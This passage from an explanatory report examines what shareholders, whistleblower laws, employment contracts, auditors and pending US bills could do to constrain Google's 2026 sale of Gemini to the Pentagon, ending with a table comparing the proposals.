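Alphabet's shareholders can also object. US rules have long let even small investors put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, so an employee who owns shares could submit one. In 2024 investors asked Alphabet to report on the dangers of misinformation from generative AI and to give a board committee formal responsibility for overseeing AI. Both proposals failed, and neither asked the company to refuse a customer.

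The founders hold 52.7% of the votes, so a proposal they opposed would lose even if every other shareholder supported it. The board can still learn from the result how much support the proposal has among the other shareholders. If all the votes are cast and both founders are opposed, a proposal that gets 24% of the total has the support of just over half of the other votes (24 / 47.3). A reader who saw only the 24% would think that investors had rejected it by about three to one.

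Even a majority vote might not help, since most shareholder proposals are requests that directors may lawfully ignore. Companies can often keep proposals about ordinary business off the ballot, and Alphabet could argue that choosing a particular customer is ordinary business. Objectors have a better chance of getting a vote on a request for a report about military AI in general. In 2026, a vote would have come too late, because Google signed the contract in April and Alphabet holds its annual meeting in June.

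### Whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection laws prohibit companies from punishing staff who report certain dangers. They do not give anyone the power to stop a contract, though a protected report can bring in a regulator who has that power.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority, among others, if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

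SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly everything the objectors feared. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also have one of the listed causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control, and mass surveillance is not listed. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The law would probably not have protected a Google researcher who reported the April deal because the Pentagon might lawfully use Gemini to choose targets.

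British law is broader in that it protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing, in the public interest, a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger is abroad. A DeepMind researcher in London who learned that Gemini was misreading images of targets would probably be protected if they warned Google's management. The protection does not cover disclosures that are themselves crimes, as leaking classified information may be. Nor does it cover a general moral objection to military work.

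Much of what staff want to say falls outside these laws, so their employment contracts matter more. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration in London at the legal limits on what DeepMind's employees may say. The agreement that Liguori published barred researchers for life from disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that after the publicity the company was considering changing existing contracts. Removing the clause would let former employees describe how Google had reached a decision without risking a lawsuit for disparagement, though it would not bind Google to any decision.

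### Auditors and new laws

Outside auditors may soon have a formal role at the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

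The reported commitments don't let an auditor examine whether a company should accept a customer. An auditor could in principle check whether a company follows its own rules on military sales, but Google's rules now require it only to weigh benefits against risks, and an auditor could hardly prove that it had weighed them wrongly. This administration also seems unlikely to write standards that make it easier for companies to refuse "all lawful use" terms, since it demanded those terms. Under Turner's framework, the company and the government would instead agree on a neutral auditor to check how the military actually uses the AI, which is information Google lacks.

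The main bills in Congress would also restrict dangerous models rather than sales to particular customers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None has become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Gemini might well have been approved, and Google could then have sold it to the Pentagon on the same terms. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a similar plan from Hassabis for a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew.

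The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is slightly more relevant to contract decisions. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company could be sued over a mistaken strike, its lawyers would have a financial reason to demand limits on targeting, or at least to find out how the customer was using the model. But the government could argue that an officer had approved the strike and that the model had done what it was asked. The draft would not cover deliberate surveillance, because that is an intended use.

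A law that restricted the Pentagon itself would work much better. If Congress banned using AI to profile Americans from purchased data, that use would normally stop being a lawful purpose under Google's contract, and Google wouldn't have to renegotiate. The ban would also cover the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's and xAI's models, so no company would lose business to a less scrupulous competitor. Under Turner's framework, the standards can be retired once Congress has passed equally strong rules with independent enforcement, provided that the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agree.

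Such a law would still be hard to enforce on classified networks, where neither the supplier nor the public can see a breach. Congress would need to give inspectors general or a court access to records of how the military uses the models. Staff would then no longer have to rely on their chief executive to enforce the limits they want.

The table sets out what each proposal would bind and how it would have affected the April deal.

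| Proposal | What it binds | On whom | Sanction | Effect on the April 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's framework | A review before signing and written reasons for overriding it | Chief scientist and chief executive | A count in a yearly internal report; assigned staff may leave the project | Some delay, perhaps better terms |
| Ethics board with a veto | The decision to sign | The company | Public breach of its promise; a lawsuit if the promise is a legal contract | Google could not have accepted these terms |
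| UK union recognition | Negotiation over pay, hours and holidays | Google, for DeepMind's UK staff | Court orders to negotiate; strikes | None |
| Right to refuse work | Which projects staff must work on | Google, for the staff it covers | Employment claims; strikes | Little, since Gemini already existed |
| Shareholder proposal | Usually nothing | Alphabet's board | Embarrassment | None |
| SB 53 | Treatment of staff who report catastrophic risks | Frontier AI companies | Lawsuits by employees | None |
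| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies | None known; the accord is voluntary | None |
| Pending US bills | Mainly the release of dangerous models | AI developers | The government could block a model | Probably none |
| A law on military uses of AI | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Courts, inspectors and control of its budget | Banned uses would fall outside "lawful" purposes |
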